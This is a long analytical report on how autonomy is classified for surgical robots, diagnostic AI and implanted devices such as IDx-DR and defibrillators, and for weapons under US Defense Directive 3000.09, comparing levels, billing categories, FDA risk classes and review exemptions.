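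The published abstract describes the system as operating "fully autonomously without human intervention", but people loaded new clips and changed tools while the robot paused. A nurse normally does this work, so the claim is fair if it refers to the surgeon's part of the job. A classifier should still record who handled the tools.

The robot best fits Level 2 on the scale of Yang and colleagues, because it performs a specific task that a person starts and makes no medical decision about whether or how to treat the patient. No level of LASR fits well. Its Level 2 covers preprogrammed actions, but this robot works out its movements from what the camera shows. Level 3 requires a surgeon to select a plan, which doesn't happen here. Levels 4 and 5 require a robot that can complete a whole procedure, and this one does only the clipping and cutting. A rater would place the robot high on the scale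 if judging by who chooses the next step, but low if judging by how much of the operation it performs. Kim and colleagues avoid the problem by claiming "step-level autonomy". A complete autonomous operation was still a future aim when the team spoke to The Robot Report in July 2025.

*Breaking Barriers in Robotic Soft Tissue Surgery* (Saeidi, Opfermann and Kam, 2021) described an older robot that sewed together sections of bowel in living pigs. It rated the robot at Level 3 of 5 because the operator chose among plans that the robot had generated. Oddly, the newer gallbladder system gets a lower number on the scale of Yang and colleagues, even though it corrects its own mistakes and gives the surgeon no such choice.

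More recent work has tested learned systems in living animals. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) describes a system that completed the removal of the appendix in three of four live rabbits and fired the cauterising instrument itself. In the fourth animal, a safety check on the arm's joints stopped the robot before the learned system touched any tissue. The system was in control for 14.7 to 34.2 seconds of each completed operation, so anyone classifying the robot would need to know who did the work before it took over. Neither scale gives a robot a higher level for operating on living tissue, although bleeding and movement make the task harder.

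### Where raters disagree

Raters disagree most about robots that cut bone to a plan. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery*, a July 2026 paper on dental implants, puts robots that drill the jaw from a preoperative plan at Level 2 on Yang and colleagues' scale. Lee and colleagues put TSolution One at Level 3. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, classify milling bone from a surgeon-validated plan as a Level 4 action. The machines differ somewhat, but the ratings vary mainly because the raters look at different things. Gumbs and colleagues stress that the machine makes the cut and the surgeon only supervises. They apply the same reasoning to laser eye surgery, which LASR's definitions would put nearer Level 2 because the surgeon sets the parameters and the laser follows a programmed sequence.

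Lee and colleagues' approach is the most useful of these for a hospital that wants to know what its surgeons must do. If a rating depends only on who makes the cut, a robot that follows a surgeon's drawing can receive the same level as one that designs its own operation, even though the surgeon has to check each for different errors.

Even careful raters may disagree about what approval means. Suppose the planning software shows the surgeon a single plan and a button to accept it. Yang and colleagues include the approval of a strategy that the machine has selected in Level 3. In LASR, a robot that selects the best plan and waits for approval meets part of the definition of Level 4. If approving a plan counts as deciding, the surgeon is still the one who decides, and the lower level seems right. If it is a formality, the higher level describes the robot better. A practical test is to find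 out whether the surgeon can alter the plan, and has the time and information to reject it. Surgeons who cannot do these things have little control, however prominent the button. (What it would mean for a machine to exercise judgment is a separate matter.)

A single robot can also have functions at different levels. The Senhance, a robot for abdominal surgery, is at LASR Level 2, and its listed features include automated camera control. If a robot moves its camera by itself while the surgeon steers the instruments, the camera may be at Level 2 and the instruments at Level 1. The table shows only the 2 because of the highest-capability rule, and a patient could easily conclude that the robot does some of the cutting. Mixed levels are becoming more common. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* (September 2026) describes a robot that managed the camera view throughout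 complete live operations while a surgeon operated. *Augmenting colonoscopy with artificial intelligence and robotic assistance* (October 2026) notes that autonomy is rarely all-or-nothing across a procedure and that researchers increasingly assess it task by task.

Scales also change as later papers describe them. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a January 2026 review, repeats the 6 percent figure for LASR Level 3 and adds that such robots can suture by themselves under supervision, but none of the three robots that Lee and colleagues put at that level sutures. Someone who relied on the later description would expect Level 3 to include a kind of robot that the original review did not find there.

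### Describing a robot without a single level

The technical report *Medical electrical equipment* (TR 60601-4-1, 2017) offers an alternative to giving a robot one number. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a standards body, prepared it with robotics specialists from the International Organization for Standardization. The report uses the term "degree of autonomy" and applies to medical electrical equipment in general, robotic or not. LASR took its four functions from the same line of work. In *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, Nagy and Haidegger (2022) explain that the levels from 0 to 5 simplify the IEC's approach to give a general picture of how far surgical robots have developed.

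The IEC describes three methods of classification. The descriptive method uses classes defined in words, the binary method uses two-way choices, and the weighted method assesses monitoring, generating, selecting and executing separately. If either a person or a machine performs each of these four functions, there are 16 possible combinations, and a scale with only six levels has to merge or ignore most of them.

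If each of the four functions must be assigned to either a person or a machine, a person performs all four with the remotely operated robot. The gallbladder system performs all four itself, except for handling tools. With TSolution One, the machine generates and executes the plan and the surgeon selects it, but both may monitor the cutting, so a two-way choice is too crude for monitoring. A weighted assessment suits shared work better, although two raters must then agree on the weights as well as the facts.

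The IEC works through six examples, including a robot that reshapes bone, a remotely operated surgical robot and the exchange of instruments during robotic surgery. Classifying instrument exchange separately would help with the gallbladder system, where people changed the tools and the robot did the rest. The IEC also advises manufacturers not to use "automatic" for a degree of autonomy and to be careful with "autonomous", because people use it to mean a high degree of autonomy without saying how high.

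The document's main purpose is to help manufacturers manage risk. It covers whether operators understand what the equipment is doing, how quickly they can react and whether they can detect a malfunction. The IEC cites aviation, where airlines often introduced automation to reduce risk, but it sometimes contributed to fatal accidents. The document is guidance, and the IEC rules it out as a basis for test procedures. A hospital cannot assume that a manufacturer has used it. A profile of four functions is also harder to compare across products than a single level. The 2017 edition is still current.

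Proposals from 2026 go further in the same direction. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, published in July, recommends reporting what the robot can do, what its software can recommend, how far the work can proceed without human input, and who sets goals and remains accountable. *The robotic PIANO*, from October, calls for a declaration for each automated function that states the conditions it needs, how it can fail, the plan for handing control back and who is responsible. These declarations would give surgery something like the operational design domain and fallback that Yang and colleagues left out when they borrowed the driving levels. They would also make a classification longer and more expensive to produce.

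Gumbs and colleagues propose another scale, which rates the operating room as a whole. Its levels run from a conventional room with paper records to a network of hospitals whose systems learn from shared data. A room could be at level 4 on this scale even if every robot in it was at Level 1 for autonomy, so anyone who reads "level 4" in a hospital's plans needs to check which scale it refers to. Gumbs and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether different raters would give the same room the same level.

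## Classifying diagnostic software and implanted devices

Diagnostic software produces information, such as a mark on an X-ray, a risk score or a diagnosis. Classifying it requires working out how much of a doctor's reasoning that information replaces. Some implanted devices also treat the patient without waiting for anyone to read the result.

### The American Medical Association's categories

The American Medical Association maintains Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), the codes US doctors use to bill for their services. Since January 2022, *CPT Appendix S* has sorted medical AI into assistive, augmentative and autonomous software. The current definitions, which the panel in charge of the codes revised in May 2026, depend on what the software produces and what part its output plays in a patient's care. Software that follows rules written by experts can fall into any of the categories,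 as can machine learning.

| Category | What the software produces | What the doctor does |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Relevant data, such as a mark on a suspicious area of a breast image | Interprets the data and writes the report |
| Augmentative | A new score, index or category, such as an estimate of blood flow in a heart artery | Interprets the result |
| Autonomous, Level I | A definite diagnosis or a specific recommendation | Accepts or rejects it |
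| Autonomous, Level II | A recommendation that will take effect after a chance to object | Can cancel it beforehand, for example after an alert |
| Autonomous, Level III | An action that starts automatically | Reviews the results and can intervene |

Autonomous software reaches its own interpretation without a doctor's involvement. Levels I and II of autonomous software differ in the same way as levels 5 and 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. At level 5 the computer acts only if a person approves, while at level 6 it acts unless a person vetoes the action.

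The categories exist mainly to help insurers pay for the right work. As Frank, Jarrin and colleagues explain in *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines* (2022), CPT codes describe what a doctor does, and the value of that work depends on time, skill, mental effort and stress. When software does some of the interpreting, the code has to show what work is left for the doctor. Frank and colleagues point out that software can also add to the doctor's work when its output is complex.

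The American Medical Association, in *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, also expects the categories to help doctors judge how much oversight a product needs. The panel has now accepted 43 codes that use them, up from one in 2021. But a code is weak evidence that a product works well, because most AI services first receive a temporary code, which allows data collection before they have the evidence of safety and effectiveness that a permanent code requires.

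Applicants had particular trouble telling assistive software from augmentative software, and the 2026 wording could still confuse them. Assistive output may include the phrase "risk for", but a risk score is augmentative. One program might flag a heart tracing as suggesting a risk of heart failure, while another rates the same risk at 7 out of 10. The two could fall into different categories even if they ran the same calculation.

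Classification also depends on the edition. The American Medical Association's *Appendix S* (2025) gave the likelihood of disease as an example of an autonomous conclusion, but the current text lists "likelihood of" among the phrases that assistive software may use.

### Five levels modelled on driving

In 2020, Bitterman, Aerts and Mak proposed a different scale with five levels: data presentation, clinical decision support, conditional automation, high automation and full automation. The last three names come from the driving levels. *Defining autonomy in medical AI*, a summary published by a Harvard research programme, describes the scale as a "risk-based model" meant to inform regulation and clinical evaluation. The levels are supposed to help decide how carefully to test a product, unlike the American Medical Association's categories, which help decide what an insurer pays for.

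The levels of the two schemes do not correspond one to one, and some of the terms are easy to confuse. The National Academy of Medicine's *Meeting the Moment* draws on Bitterman, Aerts and Mak to divide software into tools that work independently of people and "assistive" tools, which involve them to some degree. It counts HeartFlow's analysis of heart scans as assistive. Under the billing categories, estimating blood flow from such scans is augmentative. Both descriptions are correct, but a hospital that confused them could misjudge how much analysis the software does.

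*When Doctors and AI Interact* criticises the idea that responsibility can move from the doctor to the designer as the level of automation increases. It argues that autonomy is hard to define when an algorithm depends on the many people who helped to write its instructions. This is a good reason not to treat software as self-governing. It is a weaker objection to a scale that only records whether a doctor reads the image, which can be established however many people wrote the code. Such a scale still does not determine who should be held responsible for a mistake.

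### An eye examination without a specialist

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Specialists can find this damage, called diabetic retinopathy, in photographs before the patient loses much sight, but many people with diabetes see a family doctor more often than an eye specialist. IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, allows the family doctor's clinic to do the test. A staff member photographs both retinas and the software analyses the images. If it detects more than mild retinopathy, it advises a referral to a specialist. If the result is negative, it advises another test in 12 months.

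The FDA authorised the system in April 2018. Healthcare Innovation's *Study shows AI can deliver specialty-level diagnosis in primary care setting* (2018) describes it as the first medical device to use AI to detect the disease autonomously. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) provided the evidence. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes but no history of retinopathy at primary care clinics, and compared the software's results with those of a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin.

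The system correctly identified 87.2 percent of people with the disease (its sensitivity) and 90.7 percent of people without it (its specificity). The targets were to exceed 85 percent sensitivity and 82.5 percent specificity, and MedTech Dive reported that the system met both.

Suppose 1,000 people take the test and 100 of them have more than mild retinopathy. At those rates the software would find 87 and miss 13. It would also refer about 84 of the 900 people without the disease, so nearly half of all referrals would be false alarms. Whether that is acceptable depends on the alternative, which for some patients is no eye examination. The trial measured agreement with specialists' readings and did not test whether patients kept more of their sight. Abràmoff designed the system and had an interest in its success, although using an outside reading centre limits how much this could have affected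 the figures.

The system is autonomous under the CPT billing categories, which use retinal imaging as the example for that category. In February 2022, the panel changed "automated" to "autonomous" in the code for the examination. Frank and colleagues, who included Abràmoff, argued that "automated" suggests only a more efficient workflow. They added that software may run automatically on every scan without anyone judging that a particular patient needs the analysis.

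Level I is the best fit, because the system gives a diagnosis and recommends a referral, but a clinician still has to act on it. Wellnhofer (2022), in *Real-World and Regulatory Perspectives of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging*, places the same system at "full automation". That rating is higher because it reflects the absence of a person from the diagnosis itself, rather than what happens afterward. Under J3016, a system that detects one disease in one group of patients would not count as "full" automation.

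Even the clinician's right to reject a Level I recommendation protects some patients better than others. A specialist will probably catch a false alarm when the patient arrives. After a false negative, the patient isn't referred, so the mistake may go unnoticed until the next test. The family doctor could overrule the software, but would need some reason to doubt it and may not have the training to read the photographs.

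### Who answers for a wrong result

The system's creator has accepted responsibility in principle. *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*, by Abramoff, Tobey and Char, defines autonomous medical AI as systems that make clinical decisions without human oversight and whose creator "assumes medical liability". The maker of IDx-DR hosts the article on its website. The commitment is useful coming from a company that sells a diagnosis, but it does not bind courts or other manufacturers. Oddly, the definition would also let a company make its product non-autonomous simply by refusing liability.

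Responsibility is clearer when a doctor checks the software's work. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* reports that most legal experts hold professionals responsible when they confirm or reject a suggested diagnosis, as a radiologist might. Doctors could eventually face claims for ignoring accurate software as well as for trusting software too much. Nobody at the clinic confirms IDx-DR's reading, so this reasoning gives much less ground for blaming the family doctor if the reading is wrong. There would be more ground for blaming a doctor who received a positive result and failed to refer the patient.

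*From "assistant" to "autonomous"* proposes strict product liability for AI that orders medication, adjusts a device or takes similar steps without meaningful human review. An injured patient could then claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. The developer, the hospital and the companies that installed the software could divide the cost afterwards, so the patient would not have to find out which of them caused the failure. The proposal fits software that starts treatment better than software that recommends a referral.

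The FDA has since cleared other systems for the same job, including EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS in 2022. Physics World's *Commercial AI system enables autonomous detection of vision-threatening diabetic retinopathy* reported that EyeArt detected the presence and severity of disease in 97 percent of the eyes it analysed. That figure does not separate sensitivity from specificity, so it cannot be used to judge whether EyeArt is more accurate than IDx-DR.

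European regulators have approved a system that divides the work differently. ChestLink, which *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* treats as a precedent alongside IDx-DR, writes reports on normal chest X-rays without a radiologist and leaves abnormal ones to people. Anyone classifying ChestLink would therefore need to state which images the word "autonomous" covers. An important measure of safety would be how often the software reports an abnormal X-ray as normal.

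### A defibrillator that acts within seconds

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator treats dangerous heart rhythms that can kill within minutes. Surgeons usually place it under the skin of the chest, with a wire running into the heart. The device measures the time between heartbeats. If the heart beats faster than a set rate for long enough, the device checks whether the pattern looks like a dangerous rhythm. It may first try to restore a normal rhythm with a burst of small electrical pulses. If that fails, or if the rhythm is too dangerous to delay a shock, it charges and delivers one, by which time the patient may already be unconscious.

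No person decides to give the shock at that moment, but a doctor has already chosen the heart rate that triggers treatment, how long the device waits and which treatment it tries first. A longer wait avoids shocking a patient whose rhythm would have corrected itself, but delays treatment for a patient who needs it. Like the eye test, the device can produce false positives and false negatives, and a needless shock is painful.

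Level III of the billing categories comes closest to describing an implanted defibrillator. The device starts treatment automatically, and the American Medical Association expects a doctor to review Level III software over multiple interventions, much as a cardiologist reads the device's stored recordings and adjusts its settings. The fit is still poor, because Level III actions continue unless a doctor intervenes, and a doctor will rarely be present in the few seconds before a shock. Somebody beside the patient can usually suspend shocks by holding a magnet over the device, but this is of little help outside a hospital. The categories also describe services for billing, and doctors bill for implanting and checking a defibrillator, not for each shock.

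"Full automation" on Bitterman, Aerts and Mak's scale seems to fit a conventional defibrillator at the moment of treatment, but their scale covers medical AI. *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* distinguishes AI from older autonomous devices, such as insulin pumps, that follow fairly simple rules. A conventional defibrillator also follows such rules, so a scale for AI may leave it out even though it acts with less human involvement than most AI products. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics in Transformed Health Ecosystems* defines autonomous systems more broadly and includes autonomous implanted devices.

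The defibrillator also fits awkwardly into Yang and colleagues' levels for medical robots. It does one narrow job, which suggests Level 2, but no person starts that job when the heart rhythm changes. It makes a medical decision, which suggests Level 4, but only if check-ups months apart count as a doctor's supervision. LASR doesn't apply because it covers only surgical robots. A useful description of the defibrillator would include its settings, who reviews its decisions and how often, because none of the levels contains that information.

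### Why regulators use risk instead

The FDA classifies devices by their intended use and the harm they could cause, so it does not need to settle these disagreements. Class I covers low-risk products such as bandages. Class II covers moderate-risk devices, which usually must meet additional requirements for their type. Class III includes devices that sustain life or could cause serious harm, and most need the agency's strictest form of approval. Wellnhofer finds that most countries follow the same general principle of regulating devices more strictly when the hazard is greater and the potential harm more severe.

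Intended use matters because the same calculation can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. For example, a heart-rate reading may prompt someone using a fitness app to slow down, but it can trigger a shock in a defibrillator.

Some decision software is outside the three classes because Congress excluded it from the legal definition of a device in 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets that exclusion. This guidance, issued on 6 January 2026, replaced a 2022 version. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and the CITI Program, a training provider, outline the conditions, all of which the software must meet:

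1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and sensors.
2. It works with medical information, such as patient records and trusted clinical references.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without driving it.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations.

The last condition comes closest to a test of autonomy. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the review must be meant to keep the professional from relying primarily on the software when deciding about a patient. Software that fails this test counts as a device, and the FDA then considers its risk rather than assigning it a higher level of autonomy.

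IDx-DR fails the first condition because it analyses images. A program that reads a patient's record, recommends an antibiotic and shows the guideline behind its choice could meet all four. The National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports that, under the 2026 guidance, the FDA will also ease enforcement for certain software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a professional. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the FDA's commissioner presented the change as a way to promote AI, although the guidance does not specifically mention AI.

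Because risk and autonomy are separate properties, they can rank the same devices in opposite orders.

| Device | What it does without a person | FDA class |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement heart valve | Opens and closes with the flow of blood, and makes no decisions | III |
| Software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms | Draws attention to an area for a radiologist to interpret | II |
| IDx-DR | Makes a diagnosis and recommends a referral | II |
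| Implanted defibrillator | Detects a dangerous rhythm and treats it | III |

A heart valve ranks above IDx-DR for risk and below it for autonomy. Its risk is high because the patient may die if it fails, even though it makes no decisions. The defibrillator ranks high for both risk and autonomy, so the two rankings sometimes agree.

The FDA kept the mammogram software in Class III until January 2020, so for nearly two years software that helps a radiologist was in a stricter class than software that reads eye images without a specialist. This was partly because new types of device start in Class III by default, while IDx-DR used a procedure called De Novo, which lets the agency put a new device of low or moderate risk in a lower class.

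The antibiotic program could produce a similar reversal today. If it independently recommends a specific treatment for the doctor to accept or reject, it could count as autonomous at Level I for billing and still not be a medical device. The mammogram software is only assistive, but it is a device because it analyses images. A hospital that screened purchases by FDA class alone would examine the mammogram software and could miss the antibiotic program.

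## Classifying a weapon under Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (January 2023), sorts weapons by whether a person or the weapon selects the targets, and uses the answer to decide which weapons senior officials must approve. It therefore links autonomy to risk, while the FDA keeps the two separate when it sorts medical devices. Anyone classifying a weapon has to determine whether the directive covers it, who selects its targets and, if the weapon does, whether it is exempt from senior review.

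### What the directive covers

The directive applies to weapons that use lethal or non-lethal force, from design through to use in combat. It expressly includes guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It does not apply to:

- mines and unexploded ordnance
- unguided munitions, such as ordinary artillery shells
- munitions that an operator guides by hand, for example with a laser or a wire
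- cyber capabilities
- unarmed platforms, with or without people aboard
- any other system that is not a weapon system

These exclusions have little to do with how much a machine does alone. A buried mine explodes without anyone choosing the victim, so it might well count as autonomous if the directive covered mines. An unarmed surveillance drone can fly a whole mission by itself, but the directive applies only once someone fits it with a missile. A buyer therefore can't judge a product's autonomy from a supplier's claim that it is "not subject to 3000.09", even if the claim is accurate. The law of war still governs the excluded weapons.

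Targeting software is the hardest thing to classify. The directive relies on the Pentagon's general military dictionary to define "weapon system", and it is unclear whether that term covers a program that ranks possible targets on a screen at headquarters. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research organisation, argues that people still picture an autonomous weapon as a drone or a missile. But software has begun to combine sensor feeds and assign targets across a whole force, and CSIS expects it will soon order strikes without an operator. CSIS would therefore extend the definition to any agent that can select and engage targets by itself, including software that commands munitions.

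The existing definition may already cover that software if it forms a single weapon system with the munitions it commands. But if the Pentagon treats the software as a separate product, the exclusion for systems that are not weapons could apply. A new text should make clear whether the software is covered. CSIS goes further and would cover any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill. Read literally, that includes a program that schedules fuel deliveries.

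### Who selects the target

The directive's glossary defines target selection as identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. It is autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An autonomous weapon is operator-supervised if its operator can stop an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage, even when the weapon malfunctions.

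| Category | Who selects the target | The operator's part after activation |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Operator | Selects the target if they have not already done so; the weapon may do the rest |
| Autonomous | Weapon | None required |
| Operator-supervised, a kind of autonomous weapon | Weapon | Watches and can stop an engagement |

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) describes the categories as three levels, with operator-supervised weapons in the middle. Someone who classifies weapons this way may forget that supervised weapons are autonomous and wrongly conclude that the rules for autonomous weapons don't apply to them.

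A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to an operator, prioritize selected targets, time the shot and steer itself to the target. The operator must still choose what to attack. For example, a drone's software might identify ten trucks as potential targets by drawing boxes around them on a screen, and the operator would select one by tapping its box. If the software picks a truck and attacks it without waiting for the tap, the drone has made the selection.

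A missile that hits the wrong building on a person's instructions is semi-autonomous, however that person chose the building. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a June 2026 news report, describes how AI systems helped US troops identify likely targets in the war in Iran. That use came under scrutiny after a US strike hit a girls' school that had been labelled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. The report does not establish that software chose the school.

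The directive does not define "fully autonomous" or "lethal autonomous weapon system", though CSIS uses both terms. In the debate about the directive, some people use "fully autonomous" for any weapon that selects its own targets, and others only for one that nobody supervises. CSIS calls the V2U, a Russian drone, "fully autonomous", but also writes that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a machine that plans its route, navigates, finds a target and chooses how to strike it. The directive's test is narrower and does not depend on how a weapon navigates. According to Just Security, Ukrainian intelligence describes the V2U as able to select and engage targets with no operator involved. If that is accurate, the V2U meets the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon.

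Directive 3000.09 does not require a human operator in the loop. It defines a category of weapons that need no operator after activation, and it lets the department field some of them without senior review. But a Defense Department official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities.

### A tank formation that scatters

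The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may approve an attack on a "specific target group" without selecting each target in it. The glossary defines such a target group as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks or flotilla of ships.

Just Security complains that the Pentagon does not make clear how narrow a specific target group must be, though it suggests that the wording of the examples "could" rule out very broad targets, such as any armoured vehicle. The same glossary entry explicitly excludes such targets, stating that neither a general class of targets nor a specific type, such as one model of tank, is a specific target group. An operator who tells a drone to attack any tank of a certain model has therefore not selected a target. If the drone then finds and attacks such a tank, the drone has selected the target.

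The rest of the complaint is harder to answer. In Just Security's example, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to look for cover. The question is whether the drones may search for the individual tanks.

Suppose first that a surveillance aircraft has followed each tank since the operator approved the attack and sends the tanks' positions to the swarm. After the tanks separate, they are still the ones the operator selected. The definition doesn't require a group to stay in formation, so the weapon is still semi-autonomous.

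Now suppose that nobody tracked the tanks, and the drones have only a search area and software that recognises the model. A tank travelling across country at 15 miles an hour can be five miles away after 20 minutes, so each tank could be anywhere within nearly 80 square miles. A drone that finds a tank in that area cannot tell whether it belongs to the original formation, another unit, or a friendly force that uses the same model. The search area reduces the number of possible mistakes, but the drone would still be attacking a type of target rather than a discrete group.

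The directive counts missiles that find their target after launch as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that maximise the probability that only the selected targets will be in the seeker's view when it switches on. The same reasoning might cover the swarm if the area is a small valley, the flight is short and no other tanks are near. But the directive sets no minimum probability, so careful reviewers could disagree about how small the valley has to be.

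The directive is clearer about what the drones should do. Every weapon it covers must complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get more input from the operator. If the brigade approved an attack on a formation at one crossroads, the drones should stop or ask the operator. If it approved pursuing those tanks anywhere in the valley, the search may be within the commander's intention, but recognising the right tanks is still a problem.

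The scattering does not change the weapon's category during the flight, because the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on its intended use. If the designers meant the swarm to search for dispersed tanks by model, it had an autonomous mode from the start and needed senior review. If they did not, the brigade would need specific approval before using it that way. Just Security adds that if the search led to an unlawful attack, it would be unclear how to assign responsibility to the commander who approved the original target. The directive requires people who authorise or operate such weapons to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, but it does not specify who is responsible for an attack on a tank that no person selected.

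### Senior review and its exemptions

Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Two of them are the same at both stages: the under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer. The third is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. Fielding means making a weapon available for real operations, so a weapon sent to troops for operational use needs the review even if the department calls it a prototype.

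Before development, the officials check that the weapon's design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase the directive leaves undefined, and that the plans for its use account for risks to people and things that are not targets. Before fielding, they need results, including tests under realistic conditions with an enemy trying to defeat the weapon, a completed legal review, and a demonstration that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

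The directive contains a flow chart for deciding whether a weapon has to go through all this. Its questions, with the conditions from the main text added, amount to these:

1. Does an earlier senior approval cover the weapon, because it does not differ substantially from what the officials approved?
2. Is it intended for use only as a semi-autonomous weapon?
3. Is it an operator-supervised weapon that attacks only materiel, meaning equipment and not people, in local defence of a staffed installation or a crewed platform? The attack must be time-critical, leaving little time to respond, or a saturation attack, with enough weapons to overwhelm the defence.
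4. Is it an operator-supervised weapon that attacks only materiel, in defence of deployed vehicles or vessels that are remotely piloted or autonomous?
5. Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel?

If the answer to any of the five questions is "yes", the weapon follows the ordinary acquisition rules without a new senior review, so the order of the questions does not affect the result. The officials must review it only if all five answers are "no". Oddly, the fourth exemption does not mention time-critical or saturation attacks, so on a literal reading the Pentagon has more freedom to use an autonomous gun to protect an uncrewed boat than a crewed ship.

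The review is an approval requirement, not a ban. Just Security says the directive is most naturally read to mean that the US military does not currently authorise offensive fully autonomous weapons. But the text allows officials to approve them, and outsiders cannot tell from it whether they have.

In cases of urgent military need, any one of the reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review requirement. A weapon that receives a waiver is still classified as autonomous, and the record should show that it was not reviewed.

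### Three weapons

A fire-and-forget anti-tank missile is semi-autonomous, because a soldier locks it onto a particular tank before firing. The directive covers it because it is a guided munition that no operator steers by hand. If the department intends to use the missile only in this way, the answer to the second question is "yes" and it needs no senior review. Officials must still document that conclusion before formal development and again before fielding, and the missile needs testing and a legal review like any other.

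Some missiles lock on after launch, when the soldier may no longer be able to see the target. The technical specification is not enough to classify these missiles, because their category also depends on the procedures for using them, such as how far away a crew may fire and how recently someone must have seen the target.

A defensive gun on a crewed warship uses radar to detect incoming missiles, and its computer selects which to shoot at and opens fire. A sailor watches a display and can stop it. The gun is autonomous because no person selects the individual missiles, and operator-supervised because the sailor can stop it. The third exemption spares it senior review because it attacks materiel in local defence of a ship with people aboard, against an attack that leaves seconds to respond.

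The gun qualifies for that exemption only if the sailor can end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, as the definition requires. If the gun could mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile and shoot it down before anyone could react, it would lose the exemption despite having a stop button. Whoever classifies the gun should compare how long it takes to fire after selecting a target with how long a trained sailor takes to stop it.

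The third weapon is a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles until it finds something to attack. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, finds and attacks radars by detecting their emissions. Just Security calls it "arguably" autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. The argument is strong if the operator chooses only an area and a kind of target. "Enemy radars" is a general class, so an operator who chooses it has not selected a specific target group. The munition selects the target when it detects a transmitter and dives.

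The directive does not bind Israel, but it would apply if a US service proposed to acquire a similar weapon. Unless an earlier approval covered the munition, the answer to all five questions would be "no". It is not semi-autonomous, it does not perform a defensive role covered by the exemptions, and it uses explosive force. An abort button would make it operator-supervised, but it would still need the review because the exemptions for supervised weapons cover only defence. The reviewers would have to consider, for instance, what the munition would do if a civilian airport's radar was transmitting in the same area.

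Small changes in how the military plans to use these weapons can change the answer. The table assumes that no earlier approval applies.

| Changed version | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Missile sent over a ridge to find and hit any tank of one model | Autonomous | Yes |
| Gun protects a deployed supply boat with nobody aboard | Operator-supervised | No |
| Gun protects a fuel depot with no staff | Operator-supervised | Yes |
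| Gun also selects people as targets | Operator-supervised | Yes |
| Radar hunter attacks only one radar that an operator has identified | Semi-autonomous | No, if it has no autonomous mode |
| Radar hunter jams radars and carries no warhead | Autonomous | No |

### Capable of more than the Pentagon intends

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that "can" select and engage targets alone, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that "is intended to" engage only targets an operator has selected. A single weapon can meet both definitions if it is able to choose targets but the military intends it to engage only those an operator has selected. Just Security omits "is intended to" when it quotes the semi-autonomous definition, which makes the category look like a limit on what the weapon is able to do.

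The directive resolves the overlap through its exemptions from senior review. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt only if it has no mode in which it is intended to function autonomously. A drone with a setting that lets it attack without an operator's approval needs the review if the department plans to use that setting, however rarely. If the software has the same ability but the department does not plan to use it, the department can field the drone as semi-autonomous.

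The Altius drones made by Anduril, a US defence company, can recognise and track targets and carry out an entire mission, according to Just Security. Anduril has marketed them with an operator "on the loop", which corresponds to an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. But in a 2023 interview the company's chief executive said that the operator makes the final decision on whether to engage. On that account, the military uses the drones as semi-autonomous weapons even though they could operate autonomously. The account comes from the manufacturer, and a buyer would want to know whether the software requires the operator's approval or whether approval is only a rule for the crew.

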